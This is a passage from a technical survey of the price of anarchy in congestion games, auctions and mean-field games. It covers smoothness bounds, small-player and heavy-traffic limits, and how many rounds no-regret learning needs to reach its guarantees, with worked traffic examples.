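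The ten drivers on tour have regret too. Each has a cost of 100 on the day of the tour and would have had a cost of 10 by staying home, so each has a regret of 90 every twelve days, or 7.5 per day. No-regret learners would stop touring and reach the optimum. The 5/2 bound for no-regret play in affine games is therefore consistent with a ratio of 9.25 for patient players, because the bound applies to players who do not respond to threats. Such players cannot sustain the arrangements that depend on threats, good or bad.

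Crippa, Gur and Light (2022), in *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks*, compared players with the best sequence of actions with a limited number of changes, instead of the best single action. They proved that over a long horizon the price of anarchy is the same as for coarse correlated equilibria, however many changes are allowed. The comparison still takes the other players' moves as given.

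## How the bounds improve when each player is small

Threats are weaker when there are many players, which leaves only the equilibria of the stage game. Those equilibria improve as each player's share of the traffic falls. For example, if N drivers each toss a coin to choose between two identical roads, and each road's cost equals its load, the ratio of expected total cost to the optimum is 1 + 1/N, which is 1.1 for ten drivers and 1.001 for a thousand.

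The excess comes from chance crowding. The social cost is the sum of the squared loads, and the expected square of a random load is its mean squared plus its variance. Each road's load has mean N/2 and variance N/4, so coin tossing adds N/2 across the two roads to the optimal cost of N²/2. A road's load typically differs from its mean by about √N/2 cars, which grows with N but more slowly than the load itself.

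In other networks the ratio need not fall to 1, but with affine costs its limit is at most 4/3, the bound for non-atomic games.

### The proof of 4/3

The proof of 5/2 had to bound the term y(z + 1), where y is a road's optimal load, z is its current load and the 1 is the switching player's own car. If that car is negligible, the term is only yz, and

yz ≤ y² + z²/4,

because the right side minus the left is (y − z/2)². This holds for all real numbers, so it no longer matters whether loads are whole.

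Now let x be the loads at a Wardrop equilibrium and x* the optimal loads. No traveller can do better on another route at the current loads, and in particular not on the route they have in the optimum. Adding this up over all the traffic gives

C(x) ≤ the sum over e of x*_e · (a_e x_e + b_e) ≤ C(x*) + C(x)/4.

The second step uses the inequality above with y = x*_e and z = x_e, and it still holds with the constant terms included as long as b_e is not negative. So λ = 1, μ = 1/4, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. Equality holds only if the planner puts exactly half the equilibrium load on every road whose cost depends on its load, as on Pigou's narrow road.

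In the three-player game that reaches 5/2, making the players smaller removes the bad equilibrium. When everyone takes the long action, each player has a cost of 5, and a player who switches to the short action also has a cost of 5. If each player is split into two halves that choose separately, a half that switches adds only 1/2 to each of the two resources it joins. Its cost falls from 5 to 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, so everyone taking the long action is no longer an equilibrium. With a continuum of players, everyone takes the short action, which is the optimum.

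For the bounds to improve, each player's effect on the costs that others face must shrink, and adding players does not guarantee this. Three hundred drivers could form a hundred separate copies of the three-player game, and the ratio would still be 5/2, because each driver would share roads with only two others.

### Smoothness in the large

Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015), in *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games*, turned this into a method for finite games. They consider a sequence of games, one for each number of players n. The sequence is (λ, μ)-smooth in the large if for every ε > 0, however small, all games with enough players have the following property. Each player i has an alternative action s*_i such that, for every outcome s,

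C_1(s*_1, s_−1) + … + C_n(s*_n, s_−n) ≤ λ(1 + ε) · OPT + μ · C(s),

where OPT is the lowest social cost. Each such game is then smooth in the ordinary sense with constants λ(1 + ε) and μ. Its price of anarchy is therefore at most (1 + ε) · λ/(1 − μ), and the limit is at most λ/(1 − μ). The bound inherits the reach of ordinary smoothness, so it covers coarse correlated equilibria. It also covers players who do not know one another's destinations, provided that chance determines these independently.

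For congestion games, the network stays fixed, the total traffic is 1, and each of n players controls 1/n of it. The proof assigns each player an imaginary cost, which leaves their own traffic out of the load on every road they use. Players need not think this way, since the imaginary cost is only a tool. When n is large, it differs from the true cost by at most a small ε, because the cost functions are continuous. The imaginary costs also satisfy the smoothness inequality exactly, whenever every road's cost function c satisfies

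x · c(y) ≤ λ · x · c(x) + μ · y · c(y) for all loads x and y.

Going back to the true costs adds at most ε per player, or nε in total. If the optimal total cost is at least ρn for some fixed ρ > 0, the added cost is at most ε/ρ times the optimum, which we can make as small as we like by choosing ε small enough.

Affine costs satisfy the condition with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound tends to 4/3. It is also easy to write down for a given n. Let A be the largest slope a_e and K the largest number of roads on any route. A switching player's own traffic adds at most KA/n to that player's cost, so the average cost per unit of traffic at equilibrium is at most

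(4/3) · (optimal average cost + KA/n).

On the two identical roads, K and A are 1 and the optimal average is 1/2, so the bound is (4/3)(1 + 2/n). For 100 drivers this is 1.36, while the true ratio is 1.01. The optimum must not be close to zero, because the term KA/n would then dominate the bound even for quite large n.

Feldman and colleagues find the same rate whenever the slopes of the cost functions have an upper limit. The price of anarchy then exceeds the non-atomic bound by at most order 1/n. Making players small improves the bound more when road costs rise more steeply. With quadratic costs, the whole-number method gives constants 115/19 and 7/19, and so a bound of 115/12, or about 9.6, for atomic games. The limit for small players is about 1.63. For polynomials of degree d, the bound falls from order (d/log d)ᵈ to order d/log d.

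These limits also apply to no-regret play, but only once regret is small. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* points out that when the population is large, learners who react at ordinary speeds can remain far from the guarantee.

### Auctions need uncertainty about who turns up

Feldman and colleagues' main application is to auctions, where a large number of players turns out not to be enough. A bidder's utility is the value of what they win minus what they pay, and the social goal is welfare, the total value of what all the bidders win. The price of anarchy is now the optimal welfare divided by the equilibrium welfare, so 1 is still the best possible. The smoothness condition becomes

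u_1(s*_1, s_−1) + … + u_n(s*_n, s_−n) ≥ λ(1 − ε) · OPT − μ · revenue(s),

where OPT is the highest possible welfare. In the limit, the price of anarchy is at most max(1, μ)/λ.

To see why, we leave out ε. The bidders' utilities at an equilibrium then add up to at least the right side. Welfare is the sum of utilities and revenue, so welfare plus (μ − 1) times revenue is at least λ · OPT. If μ is at most 1, welfare alone is at least λ · OPT. If μ is above 1, then μ times welfare is at least λ · OPT, because revenue cannot exceed welfare when bidders can stay out and so never expect a loss.

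In a uniform-price auction with k units of a good, the k highest bids win and every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit. Bidders may hold back bids to keep the price down, even when each is small. Feldman and colleagues give an example from Jeroen Swinkels in which k bidders compete for k units. Each wants up to two units and has two values drawn at random between 2 and 3, the higher one for the first unit. Suppose everybody bids their true value for the first unit and zero for the second. Each then gets one unit for free. To win a second, a bidder would have to bid at least 2, which would raise the price to at least 2 on both units. The bidder would pay at least 4 more for something worth at most 3. These bids are therefore an equilibrium however large k is, with welfare of about 2.67 per unit against an optimum of about 2.75.

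Suppose each bidder stays away with probability 1/10. About a tenth of the units are then left over after the first-unit bids, and any positive bid for a second unit wins one at a price of zero. The equilibrium breaks down because bidders no longer know exactly what the lowest winning bid will be.

The general theorem covers a fixed number of different goods sold in simultaneous uniform-price auctions. It requires the following:

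- Each bidder independently fails to turn up with a fixed probability δ, strictly between 0 and 1, and the others bid without knowing who is absent.
- The number of units of each good is known and grows at least in proportion to n.
- Each bidder wants at most a fixed number of units of each good, and values and bids have fixed upper limits. Any bundle at all is worth at least some fixed positive amount.

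Under these conditions the auctions are (1, 1)-smooth in the large, and every equilibrium reaches a fraction 1 − O(1/√n) of the optimal welfare. This holds even if bidders value goods only in combination, although the auctions let them bid on each good separately. Without these conditions, when goods can be complements, the loss can grow roughly as √m, where m is the number of goods.

The proof again uses an imaginary utility, calculated as if the price were the one that would hold in the bidder's absence and the bidder could buy as much as they want at it. A bidder can bid the value of their whole optimal bundle for every unit in it. Either they win the bundle, or some price already exceeds what the bundle is worth, and in both cases their utility is at least the bundle's value minus its current price. Summing this bound over bidders gives OPT minus revenue, hence the constants 1 and 1.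 The optimal bundle depends on who turns up, so the bidder draws an imaginary list of absentees at random and bids on the bundle that would be optimal under that list.

The imaginary utility is close to the true one only if a bidder is unlikely to affect the price, which random absence ensures when there are many units. When each bidder wants one unit, the probability that exactly q of the bids that arrive are above a given level is at most 2/√(qδ(1 − δ)). With 10,000 units and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.067, and halving it takes four times as many units. Convergence is slower than in congestion games, where one driver's effect is of order 1/n at every load and no randomness is necessary. Auctions need randomness because a single bid can move the price by a large amount if it falls at the cutoff between winning and losing.

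Inefficiency can persist in large markets when supply, rather than attendance, is random. In a counterexample by Feldman and colleagues, a third of the n bidders want only good A and a third want only good B, each at a value of 1/2. The remaining third are flexible and value one unit of either good at 1. The supply of each good is uniformly random between zero and n/3. In one equilibrium, each flexible bidder picks a good at random and bids 1 for it. Bidding on both does not help, because a bidder who wins both pays at least 1/2 for each and gets a total value of only 1. Flexible bidders therefore often compete for the scarce good while the plentiful one goes to low-value bidders. As n grows, the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare converges to 22/21 with two goods, and it can approach 8/7 with many goods.

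For greedy auctions, the proof works with random supply but not with random attendance. Each bidder wants copies of one particular bundle of at most d goods, and the auctioneer serves bids from the highest down while supplies last. If the probability that supply equals any exact number of units goes to zero as the market grows, the price of anarchy tends to at most d. With random attendance, one extra bidder for a single good can block a bid for a bundle, which frees a unit of another good and changes its price. A bidder's effect on prices therefore need not fade as the market grows, so the proof fails, though this does not show that the equilibria themselves are bad.

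### Small players and rarely present players

Feldman and colleagues bound the ratio without describing the equilibria. On the two identical roads, their bound tends to 4/3, although the true ratio tends to 1. In *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) found that whether the equilibria themselves approach a Wardrop equilibrium depends on what makes the players small.

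In the first setting, every player is always present, the number of players grows, the largest player's traffic w tends to zero, and the traffic between each origin and destination tends to a fixed amount. The random loads in every mixed equilibrium then converge to the loads of a Wardrop equilibrium, even if players differ in size and no pure equilibrium exists. The proof shows that the variance of the load on any road is at most w/4 times the total traffic, so the randomness disappears as w tends to zero. A player's own effect on a load is at most w, so the condition that no player gains by switching becomes Wardrop's condition in the limit.

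The price of anarchy of each network therefore converges to that network's non-atomic value, and so does the ratio for its best equilibrium. On the Braess network with two players, neither takes the free link in the best equilibrium, which is optimal. With three or more players, at most one can avoid the link in equilibrium, and with ten, even the best equilibrium has a ratio of 1.27, close to the limit of 4/3.

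If every road's slope stays between two positive limits and does not change abruptly, the typical error in a load is at most a constant times √w. The two-road example, where each driver tosses a coin, shows that the order √w cannot be improved. With total traffic 1 and N drivers, the share on each road typically differs from 1/2 by 1/(2√N), which is 5 percentage points for 100 drivers. The ratio 1 + 1/N converges faster than the loads because the extra cost depends on the square of this error.

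The constant gets very large when some roads are nearly flat. In an example by Cominetti and colleagues, drivers from two origins choose between a road of their own and a route through a shared road. The shared road's cost equals its load, and every other road's cost is 0.01 times its load. With 2,650 drivers from the first origin and 2,703 from the second, one atomic equilibrium sends 25 drivers from the first and 1 from the second through the shared road. At the Wardrop equilibrium, the numbers are 0 and 26.5. Each driver is a tiny share of the traffic, but it takes 25 drivers on the flat roads to offset a cost difference equal to one driver's effect on the shared road. The two outcomes differ by only about 0.02% in total cost, so a forecast can be accurate about the social cost even when it is inaccurate about who drives where.

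In the second setting, every player is a full car but is rarely on the road. Each takes part independently with a small probability u, and the expected traffic stays fixed as the number of potential drivers grows. The loads now remain random in the limit. They follow Poisson distributions, which describe how many of a great many independent, unlikely events happen. A driver who does set out still adds a whole car, so the cost they expect on a road with mean load x is

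E[c(1 + X)], where X is Poisson with mean x.

For a road with affine cost ax + b, the adjusted cost is a(x + 1) + b. The mean loads are a Wardrop equilibrium of the non-atomic game with these adjusted costs, and the price of anarchy converges to that of the non-atomic game.

The two ways of making players small can give different ratios on the same roads, and neither always gives the better ratio. The table shows the limits for one unit of expected traffic.

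| Network | Many small players | Players rarely present |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical roads, cost x each | 1 | 1 |
| Braess network | 4/3 | 1 |
| Two roads, costs x and 2 | 1 | 8/7 |

On the Braess network with rarely present drivers, each load-dependent stretch costs 1 + x. Taking two of them never costs less than taking one plus the stretch that costs 1, so nobody uses the free link. On the roads in the last row, the first road costs a small player at most 1, so small players always take it, which is also what a planner would choose. The same road costs a rarely present driver 1 + x, which is still no more than the other road's cost of 2, so everyone takes it at an expected cost of 2. A planner would send half of the drivers to the other road, for an average cost of 7/4.

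The adjusted costs are affine with nonnegative constants whenever the original ones are, so 4/3 remains the limiting bound. Cominetti and colleagues cite an earlier result that this bound also holds for finite games in which no player takes part with a probability above 1/4. They conjecture that a similar threshold exists for costs of higher degree. The distance between the finite game's distribution of loads and the Poisson limit is at most of order √u, again if adjusted slopes stay above a positive constant and costs do not grow extremely fast, a growth condition that all polynomials meet.

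Cominetti and colleagues argue that the Poisson version is closer to real traffic. They plot the number of cars on one road segment in Dublin in ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings over two years, and the counts stay close to a Poisson distribution with the same mean. This supports random participation but is weak evidence of equilibrium, because their convergence result gives Poisson loads for any fixed choice of routes. Drivers who ignored congestion would produce the same pattern.

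### What fails when a player stays large

All these results need the largest player's share of the traffic to tend to zero. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (Wu, Möhring and colleagues, 2021) shows that growth in total traffic is not enough without this condition. For example, two hauliers each move n units, and each must use a single road. The delay on a road carrying x units is x on the first road and 2x on the second. If both hauliers use the first road, each has a delay of 2n and would have the same delay alone on the second, so this is an equilibrium, with a total delay of 4n². Putting one haulier on each road gives a total delay of n² + 2n² = 3n². The ratio is therefore 4/3 for every n, while negligible drivers on the same roads would reach the optimum. Raising the second road's delay to 2.01x makes both hauliers strictly prefer the first road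 and leaves the ratio at about 1.33.

With players of very different sizes the ratio can be higher. Van den Bosse and colleagues give a road network for two players in which it approaches 2 as one player's weight grows relative to the other's. A version with two roads gives the same numbers. A lorry that counts as 100 cars and a single car choose between a road whose cost equals its load and one that always costs 101. If both take the first road, each has a delay of 101, and neither gains by moving. If the lorry moved, its delay would stay at 101 and the car's would fall to 1, reducing the total from 202 to 102, a ratio of 1.98. This total counts both delays equally. If delay is weighted by load, the ratio is only 1.01, because the car's delay then counts for little.

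Making players smaller can raise the ratio. In another example by Wu and colleagues, two players with 2 units each choose between a road that costs x² per unit when it carries x units and one that always costs 2 per unit. Both choose the second road, since the first would cost them at least 4 per unit. A planner who cannot split their loads would do the same, so the ratio is 1. If the 4 units belonged to many drivers with negligible loads, some would use the first road until its cost reached 2 per unit. The total cost would be the same, but a planner could now do better, and the ratio would be about 1.16.

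Real traffic mixes the two kinds of player. Cominetti and colleagues leave open what happens when courier firms or navigation services control a noticeable share of the traffic and everyone else drives alone. They conjecture that the limit is a game between negligible players and large ones who can divide their traffic among routes. Whether large players can do so matters even in simple cases. Suppose a courier firm has 45% of the traffic on the roads that cost x and 2x, and must send all its vans one way. If the vans take the second road and everyone else takes the first, the vans have a delay of 0.9 and would have a delay of 1 on the first road. The others have a delay of 0.55, so nobody gains by switching, and the total cost is about 6% above the optimum. If the firm could split its fleet, the first road would carry two thirds of all traffic at equilibrium, which is the optimum.

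## Heavy traffic and mean-field limits

The limits discussed so far keep total traffic fixed and divide it among ever smaller players, which brings the price of anarchy to its non-atomic value. In the heavy-traffic limit, traffic grows while the roads stay the same, as when a city gains commuters but builds no new streets. The price of anarchy then usually falls to 1. Mean-field games, like non-atomic games, have a fixed mass of negligible players, but each player controls a state that changes over time. Mean-field equilibria usually remain inefficient.

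### Pigou's roads at every level of demand

Suppose T units of traffic, instead of 1, travel on Pigou's two roads. As before, a planner puts at most 1/2 on the narrow road, while selfish drivers keep joining it until its load reaches 1.

- Up to T = 1/2, everybody takes the narrow road in both cases, and the ratio is 1.
- Between 1/2 and 1, selfish drivers all take the narrow road, for a total of T². The planner's total is T − 1/4, and the ratio rises to 4/3.
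- Above 1, every additional driver takes the wide road in both cases. The totals are T and T − 1/4, so the ratio falls back towards 1.

The planner's saving stays at 1/4 as the number of drivers and the total grow. Scarsini does the same calculation for the Braess network in *Games on Networks*, where the ratio reaches exactly 1 at T = 2. From that demand on, the two load-dependent stretches are so busy that the free link between them is no longer a shortcut.

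| Demand | Pigou's roads | Braess network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.143 |
| 2 | 1.143 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.026 | 1 |

The 4/3 bound is still tight at every demand T, because some network attains it, such as Pigou's roads with the cost of the wide road raised from 1 to T. But the ratio of any fixed network tends to 1 as demand grows. Steeper costs raise the highest ratio more than they raise the ratio at high demand. If the narrow road costs x⁴ and the wide road costs 1, the ratio is about 2.15 at T = 1 and 1.06 at T = 10.

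A planner can remove the inefficiency on Pigou's roads without knowing the demand T. A toll of 1/2 on the narrow road stops drivers from joining it once its load reaches 1/2, and this is optimal for every T. Scarsini reports that such demand-independent tolls exist whenever each road's cost is a constant plus a multiple of x^β, with the same β for all roads. For other smooth, increasing costs, some network of two parallel roads has no such toll.

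### Why drivers and planner come to agree

Traffic engineers often use this form of cost, a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, usually with β = 4. In heavy traffic the constants become negligible and each road costs about b_e · x^β. Selfish drivers minimise the potential, which is the sum of b_e · x_e^(β+1)/(β + 1) over all roads, while the planner minimises the sum of b_e · x_e^(β+1). The two sums differ only by the factor β + 1, so the same traffic flow minimises both.

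In light traffic, the constant terms in the travel times dominate instead. If each group of drivers with a common start and destination has a single quickest route when the roads are empty, then at low enough demand both the equilibrium and the optimum put every driver on their group's quickest route, and the price of anarchy is exactly 1.

Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, extended this to roads with different kinds of cost. They proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic for every network with polynomial costs, if each group keeps a fixed share of the total demand. Their general condition uses regular variation. A function g varies regularly in heavy traffic if g(tx)/g(t) approaches a finite, nonzero limit as t grows, for every x > 0. Doubling a very large load then multiplies the cost by a nearly constant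 factor. Polynomials and logarithms vary regularly, but exponentials don't, since e^(2t)/e^t grows without limit.

The theorem compares every road's cost with one regularly varying benchmark. A road is fast if its cost becomes negligible relative to the benchmark, slow if its cost becomes infinitely larger, and tight if the ratio of its cost to the benchmark approaches a positive number. A route has the same type as its slowest road, and a group has the same type as the fastest route open to it. If no group is slow and at least one is tight, the price of anarchy tends to 1. The same definitions work in light traffic, as t tends to zero, although a road that is fast in one limit is often slow in the other.

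Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also computed the ratio for a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, with 528 pairs of origins and destinations and five routes for each pair. They used assumed delay functions rather than measurements of drivers. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour, then rises above 1, and falls back to about 1.005 by the median demand of 360,000. They also cite Monnot and colleagues, who used data on thousands of commuting students in Singapore to estimate an upper limit on the ratio there of between 1.11 and 1.22.

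The ratio can stay above 1 in heavy traffic if the groups' shares of demand are not fixed. Suppose that one unit of traffic always uses Pigou's roads while a second group grows without limit on a separate road that costs nothing. The ratio then stays at 4/3. If the separate road instead costs its load n, the total cost is n² + 1 at equilibrium and n² + 3/4 at the optimum, so the ratio tends to 1. Wu, Möhring and Xu (2018), in *Selfishness need not be bad*, excluded free routes and proved that the ratio then tends to 1 for all polynomial costs, however unevenly the groups grow. Their method, asymptotic decomposition, splits the game in the limit into smaller games and analyses them one after another. One group can be badly off even when the ratio for the whole network is near 1. When the separate road costs n, for example, the drivers on Pigou's roads still have 4/3 of their optimal cost.

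### A network that never becomes efficient

Without regular variation, the ratio can stay above 1 at every level of demand. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with three parallel roads, whose costs are

x^d · [1 + ½ sin(log x)], x^d and x^d · [1 + ½ cos(log x)],

where d is a whole number of at least 2. All three costs are smooth, increasing and convex, and all stay within constant multiples of x^d. But the first and third roads take turns at being cheaper than the second as the load grows, and this never settles down.

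Multiplying every load by e^(2π), about 535, leaves the sine and cosine unchanged and multiplies every cost by the same number. Equilibrium and optimum therefore scale together, and the ratio is the same at demands T and e^(2π)T. The equilibrium and optimum equations never have a common solution, so the ratio is above 1 at every demand. As demand grows, the ratio keeps oscillating between two values greater than 1.

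With d = 2 and a demand of about 2.82, the total cost at equilibrium is only about 0.3% above the optimum. The example shows that convexity and polynomial-like growth are not enough to prove efficiency, but it gives little reason to expect large losses on real roads.

### How fast the ratio falls

The rate depends on how different the roads are. For two parallel roads that cost x and x², the formulas of Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give a ratio of about 1 + T/4 in light traffic and 1 + 0.089/√T in heavy traffic. For polynomial costs in general, the heavy-traffic ratio is at most

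1 + K_1/T + K_a/T^a, with a = 1 − d/d_slow,

where K_1 and K_a are constants for the network. Here d is the degree of the benchmark and d_slow is the lowest degree among the slow roads. If no road is slow, the last term disappears.

Convergence is faster when all roads have costs of the Bureau of Public Roads form with the same β. In *Selfishness need not be bad*, Wu, Möhring and Chen (2017) proved that the price of anarchy then exceeds 1 by at most order 1/T^β, and presented this as confirmation of a conjecture by O'Hare and colleagues. But the conjectured rate was 1/T^(2β). Wu and colleagues later reported examples in which that rate fails, and proved that the excess shrinks faster than 1/T^β. The conjectured rate does hold in some simple cases, such as two roads that cost x and x + 1. Once demand exceeds 1, optimal routing always reduces the total cost by 1/8, while the total cost grows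 like T²/2, so the price of anarchy is about 1 + 1/(4T²).

The average driver's avoidable delay can grow even as the price of anarchy falls. On the roads with travel times x and x², raising demand from 1 to 100 lowers the ratio from about 1.036 to 1.008 but raises the average avoidable delay from 0.013 to 0.73, because the trip takes much longer.

Wu, Möhring and Chen found a price of anarchy of almost 1 using traffic data from within Beijing's second ring road. They argued that neither congestion charges nor route guidance could much reduce total travel time at current demand. This conclusion follows for measures that only move the same drivers to other routes. A charge that persuades some people to travel at another time or by train lowers demand, and the price of anarchy does not measure that gain.

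### Heavy traffic with players of noticeable size

Wu and colleagues extended the heavy-traffic results to atomic games, in which the largest player controls d_max units of the total demand T. They rescaled the game so that total demand is 1 and divided all costs by T^β. A player who switches then changes any road's cost by at most a constant times d_max/T, so an atomic equilibrium is almost a Wardrop equilibrium. If nobody can gain more than a small ε by switching, the total cost differs from that of a Wardrop equilibrium by at most order √ε.

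For polynomials of equal degree, the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is therefore at most

1 + O(1/T) + O(√(d_max/T)).

For mixed equilibria, the last term becomes the sixth root of d_max/T, which is a weak guarantee for realistic numbers. With 1,000 equal cars, the square root is about 0.03 and the sixth root about 0.32, before multiplying by constants that grow quickly with the number of routes. The true excess can be far smaller. For example, it is 1/1,000 when drivers choose between two identical roads by tossing a coin. The bound for mixed equilibria also applies to the realized cost, with a probability that tends to 1.

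When polynomial degrees differ, a small d_max/T is not enough. Wu and colleagues require d_max itself to stay below a fixed limit, because a group whose demand hardly grows can still matter to the total.

Heavy traffic also reduces some of the inefficiency caused by negative coefficients. The proof for equal degrees holds whatever the signs of the lower-order terms, provided that costs stay nonnegative and never fall with load. On the two roads with cost x − 0.99, for example, the ratio falls from 51 for two drivers who toss coins to about 1.01 for 100 drivers. All these results describe equilibria, but learners with a fixed step size can be less likely to reach one as demand grows.

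### Games in which players steer a changing state

In a mean-field game, each of infinitely many players controls a state, such as a position, a stock of goods or a bank balance. The state drifts in the direction the player chooses, but random shocks also move it. Over a fixed period, each player incurs one cost for effort and another that depends on their own state and the distribution of everyone else's.

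In equilibrium, each player's plan is the best one available given a forecast of how the distribution will evolve, and the distribution evolves as forecast when everyone follows these plans. Two equations express these conditions. One works backward in time from the end of the period to find the best plan, and the other works forward from the start to find the distribution. Because players react to the crowd as a whole and do not observe one another, they cannot make the threats that the folk theorem relies on.

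Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, compared these equilibria with the plan a central planner would choose. Each player's cost depends on their own state and on the distribution of the crowd. The planner's equations contain one extra term, which measures how much the average player's cost changes when slightly more of the crowd moves to a given state. Each player ignores this effect, as drivers on Pigou's narrow road do. They proved that an equilibrium can be efficient only if the extra term is zero for the whole period.

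Mean-field equilibria are seldom efficient from every starting distribution. If everyone bears the same crowd cost whatever their own state, as with smog over a city, such efficiency requires that cost to be constant. A potential function does not help much. *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (2017) describes mean-field equilibria as inefficient in general when the game has no potential, but Cardaliaguet and Rainer show that if F derives from a potential, every starting distribution has an efficient equilibrium only when F vanishes. As in Rosenthal's congestion games, the function that selfish players minimise is generally not the social cost.

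They bound the difference between equilibrium and optimal cost instead of the ratio, which has little meaning in their setting. S denotes the square of the extra term, added up over time and all states. The difference is at least a constant times S², when S is computed without short intervals at the start and end. Under further convexity assumptions, the difference is at most a constant times √S. The constants depend on the game, so there is no universal constant like 4/3.

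### A mean-field game with a computable ratio

Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, obtained explicit ratios for linear-quadratic games, in which states change linearly and costs are quadratic. In a simplified example, all players start at position 1, and each can move at speed v for one unit of time, at a cost of v²/2. At the end, each incurs a further cost of twice the squared distance between their position and half the average position.

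If players expect a final average of m, each chooses v to minimise v²/2 + 2(1 − v − m/2)². At equilibrium everyone ends at m = 1 − v, which gives v = 2m and so m = 1/3. The cost per player is 2/9 + 1/18 = 5/18. A planner minimises (1 − m)²/2 + m²/2 and stops at m = 1/2, for a cost of 1/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/9. Players move too far because each step lowers the average, which moves the target further from everybody else.

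Random differences between players bring the ratio closer to 1. If the starting positions have mean 1 and variance 1, correcting the spread adds 0.4 to both the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost, and the ratio falls to about 1.04. If the mean starting position is zero, the ratio is exactly 1, since only the movement of the mean is inefficient.

Carmona and colleagues give the exact conditions for a ratio of 1. In this example, the players' target must be either the average itself or a fixed point that does not depend on the others. They also let single coefficients become very large or very small:

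- As effort becomes prohibitively costly, the ratio tends to 1.
- Making each player's control more powerful does not generally remove the inefficiency, and the limit is above 1 except for special combinations of coefficients.
- If a player's own effort loses its effect on their state while the group's average effort keeps its effect, the ratio also stays above 1. Nobody then has a reason to make an effort that would benefit everyone.

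### How rare bad outcomes are

Worst-case bounds do not show how often bad outcomes occur. In *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, Lacker and Ramanan (2017) study one-shot games in which each player independently draws a random type, such as a destination, that determines their available actions. As the number of players grows, the equilibria approach those of a non-atomic game. The main results are large deviation principles, which describe how quickly the probability of an atypical equilibrium shrinks as the population grows. The paper also describes how players behave when such an equilibrium occurs, and derives probabilistic bounds on the price of anarchy in congestion games.

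For example, suppose that each of n people in Pigou's network independently needs to travel with probability 1/4, and that the cost of the narrow road is the number of its drivers divided by n. The equilibrium is optimal unless more than half of the people travel. By a standard bound, the probability of this is below e^(−0.144n), which is less than one in a million for 100 people, although the worst-case price of anarchy over all possible types is still close to 4/3.

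This kind of result covers unlucky draws of types. If the limiting non-atomic game has both a good and a bad equilibrium, the result does not make the bad one rare, because a large population with typical types could settle at either.

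## How many rounds a learning guarantee needs

Early in play, the regret term in the repeated-play inequality can be larger than all the other terms. The guarantee for learning players is therefore useful only if regret becomes small within the number of rounds people actually play.

Multiplicative weights update gives the standard rate. Suppose that a player has d actions, that costs lie between 0 and M, and that the player sees the cost of every action after each round, including those not taken. The rule multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−η · cost), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Whatever the other players do, regret over T rounds is at most

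ln d/η + η · M² · T/8.

The first term comes from starting without knowing which action is best, and it falls as the player reacts more strongly. The second comes from reacting to costs that may reverse in the next round, so it rises with stronger reactions. The sum is lowest at η = √(8 ln d/T)/M, where the average regret per round is at most M · √(ln d/(2T)). Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many rounds. No rule can guarantee average regret of a lower order than 1/√T if an adversary picks the costs.

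### Two identical roads and a 10% error

Let N drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, choose between two roads whose cost equals their load. The largest possible cost is M = N, when everyone takes the same road, and the optimal cost is N/2 each. The costs of the two roads always add up to N, so one of them had an average cost of at most N/2. The drivers' average cost can therefore exceed the optimum by no more than their average regret. For an error of 10% the regret must be at most N/20:

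N · √(ln 2/(2T)) ≤ N/20, so T ≥ 200 · ln 2, or about 139 rounds.

The number of drivers cancels out, so reaching an error of 1% takes about 13,900 rounds, or 38 years of daily trips, however many drivers there are. On other networks with affine costs, regret of 10% of the optimal cost raises the non-atomic bound by 10%, from 4/3 to about 1.47.

### Whether a larger population waits longer

Chotibut and colleagues argue that the regret bound does take longer to become negligible as the population N grows, because the largest possible cost, and therefore the bound, is of order N. They reject the usual remedy of rescaling costs to lie between 0 and 1, because the unit of regret is then the worst possible traffic jam. If every driver in New York took the same road, that jam would last hundreds or thousands of hours, and they expect the regret to take something like hundreds of years to become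 negligible.

More drivers need more rounds to bring regret below a fixed level. Getting it below one unit of cost, the delay that a single car adds, takes about 350,000 rounds with 1,000 drivers and about 35 million with 10,000. But the price of anarchy is a ratio, and the equilibrium cost on the two roads also grows with the number of drivers, so the guarantee depends on regret relative to that cost.

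Their argument also holds for drivers who ignore the scale of costs when they set the step size. With η = 1/√T, the second term of the regret bound grows with N², and 1,000 drivers need about 6 million rounds for a 10% error. Part of this delay is real and not just the result of a loose bound. Chotibut and colleagues' stability condition implies that loads on the two roads can settle only once the step size times N is below 4. If the step size on day t is 1/√t, 1,000 drivers have to wait until day 62,500. If the population also grows as c√t with c above 4, the product stays above 4 and the loads never settle.

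When the step size is scaled to M, the guarantee depends on r, the largest possible cost divided by the equilibrium cost. On identical roads, where the equilibrium is optimal, the relative error after T rounds is at most r · √(ln d/(2T)). Suppose N drivers choose among m roads, each with cost xᵖ when x drivers use it. Each driver's cost is (N/m)ᵖ at equilibrium and Nᵖ if everyone takes the same road, so r = mᵖ. The number of rounds needed to guarantee a given error therefore grows as m²ᵖ ln m and does not depend on N. With p = 4, the usual exponent in traffic engineering, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% takes about 8,900 rounds on two roads and 360,000 on three.

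Population matters again when roads also have a fixed travel time. Suppose each of two roads costs 1 + 0.15 · (x/K)⁴, where K is its capacity. If there is just enough traffic to fill both roads to capacity, the cost is 1.15 at equilibrium and 3.4 if everyone takes the same road, and the guarantee needs about 300 rounds. With twice the traffic, these costs are 3.4 and 39.4, and the guarantee needs about 4,700 rounds. As traffic grows further, the number of rounds levels off towards 8,900, the figure for a pure fourth-power cost. The claim of Chotibut and colleagues is therefore correct on such roads until the number of rounds levels off, but wrong for relative error on purely linear roads.

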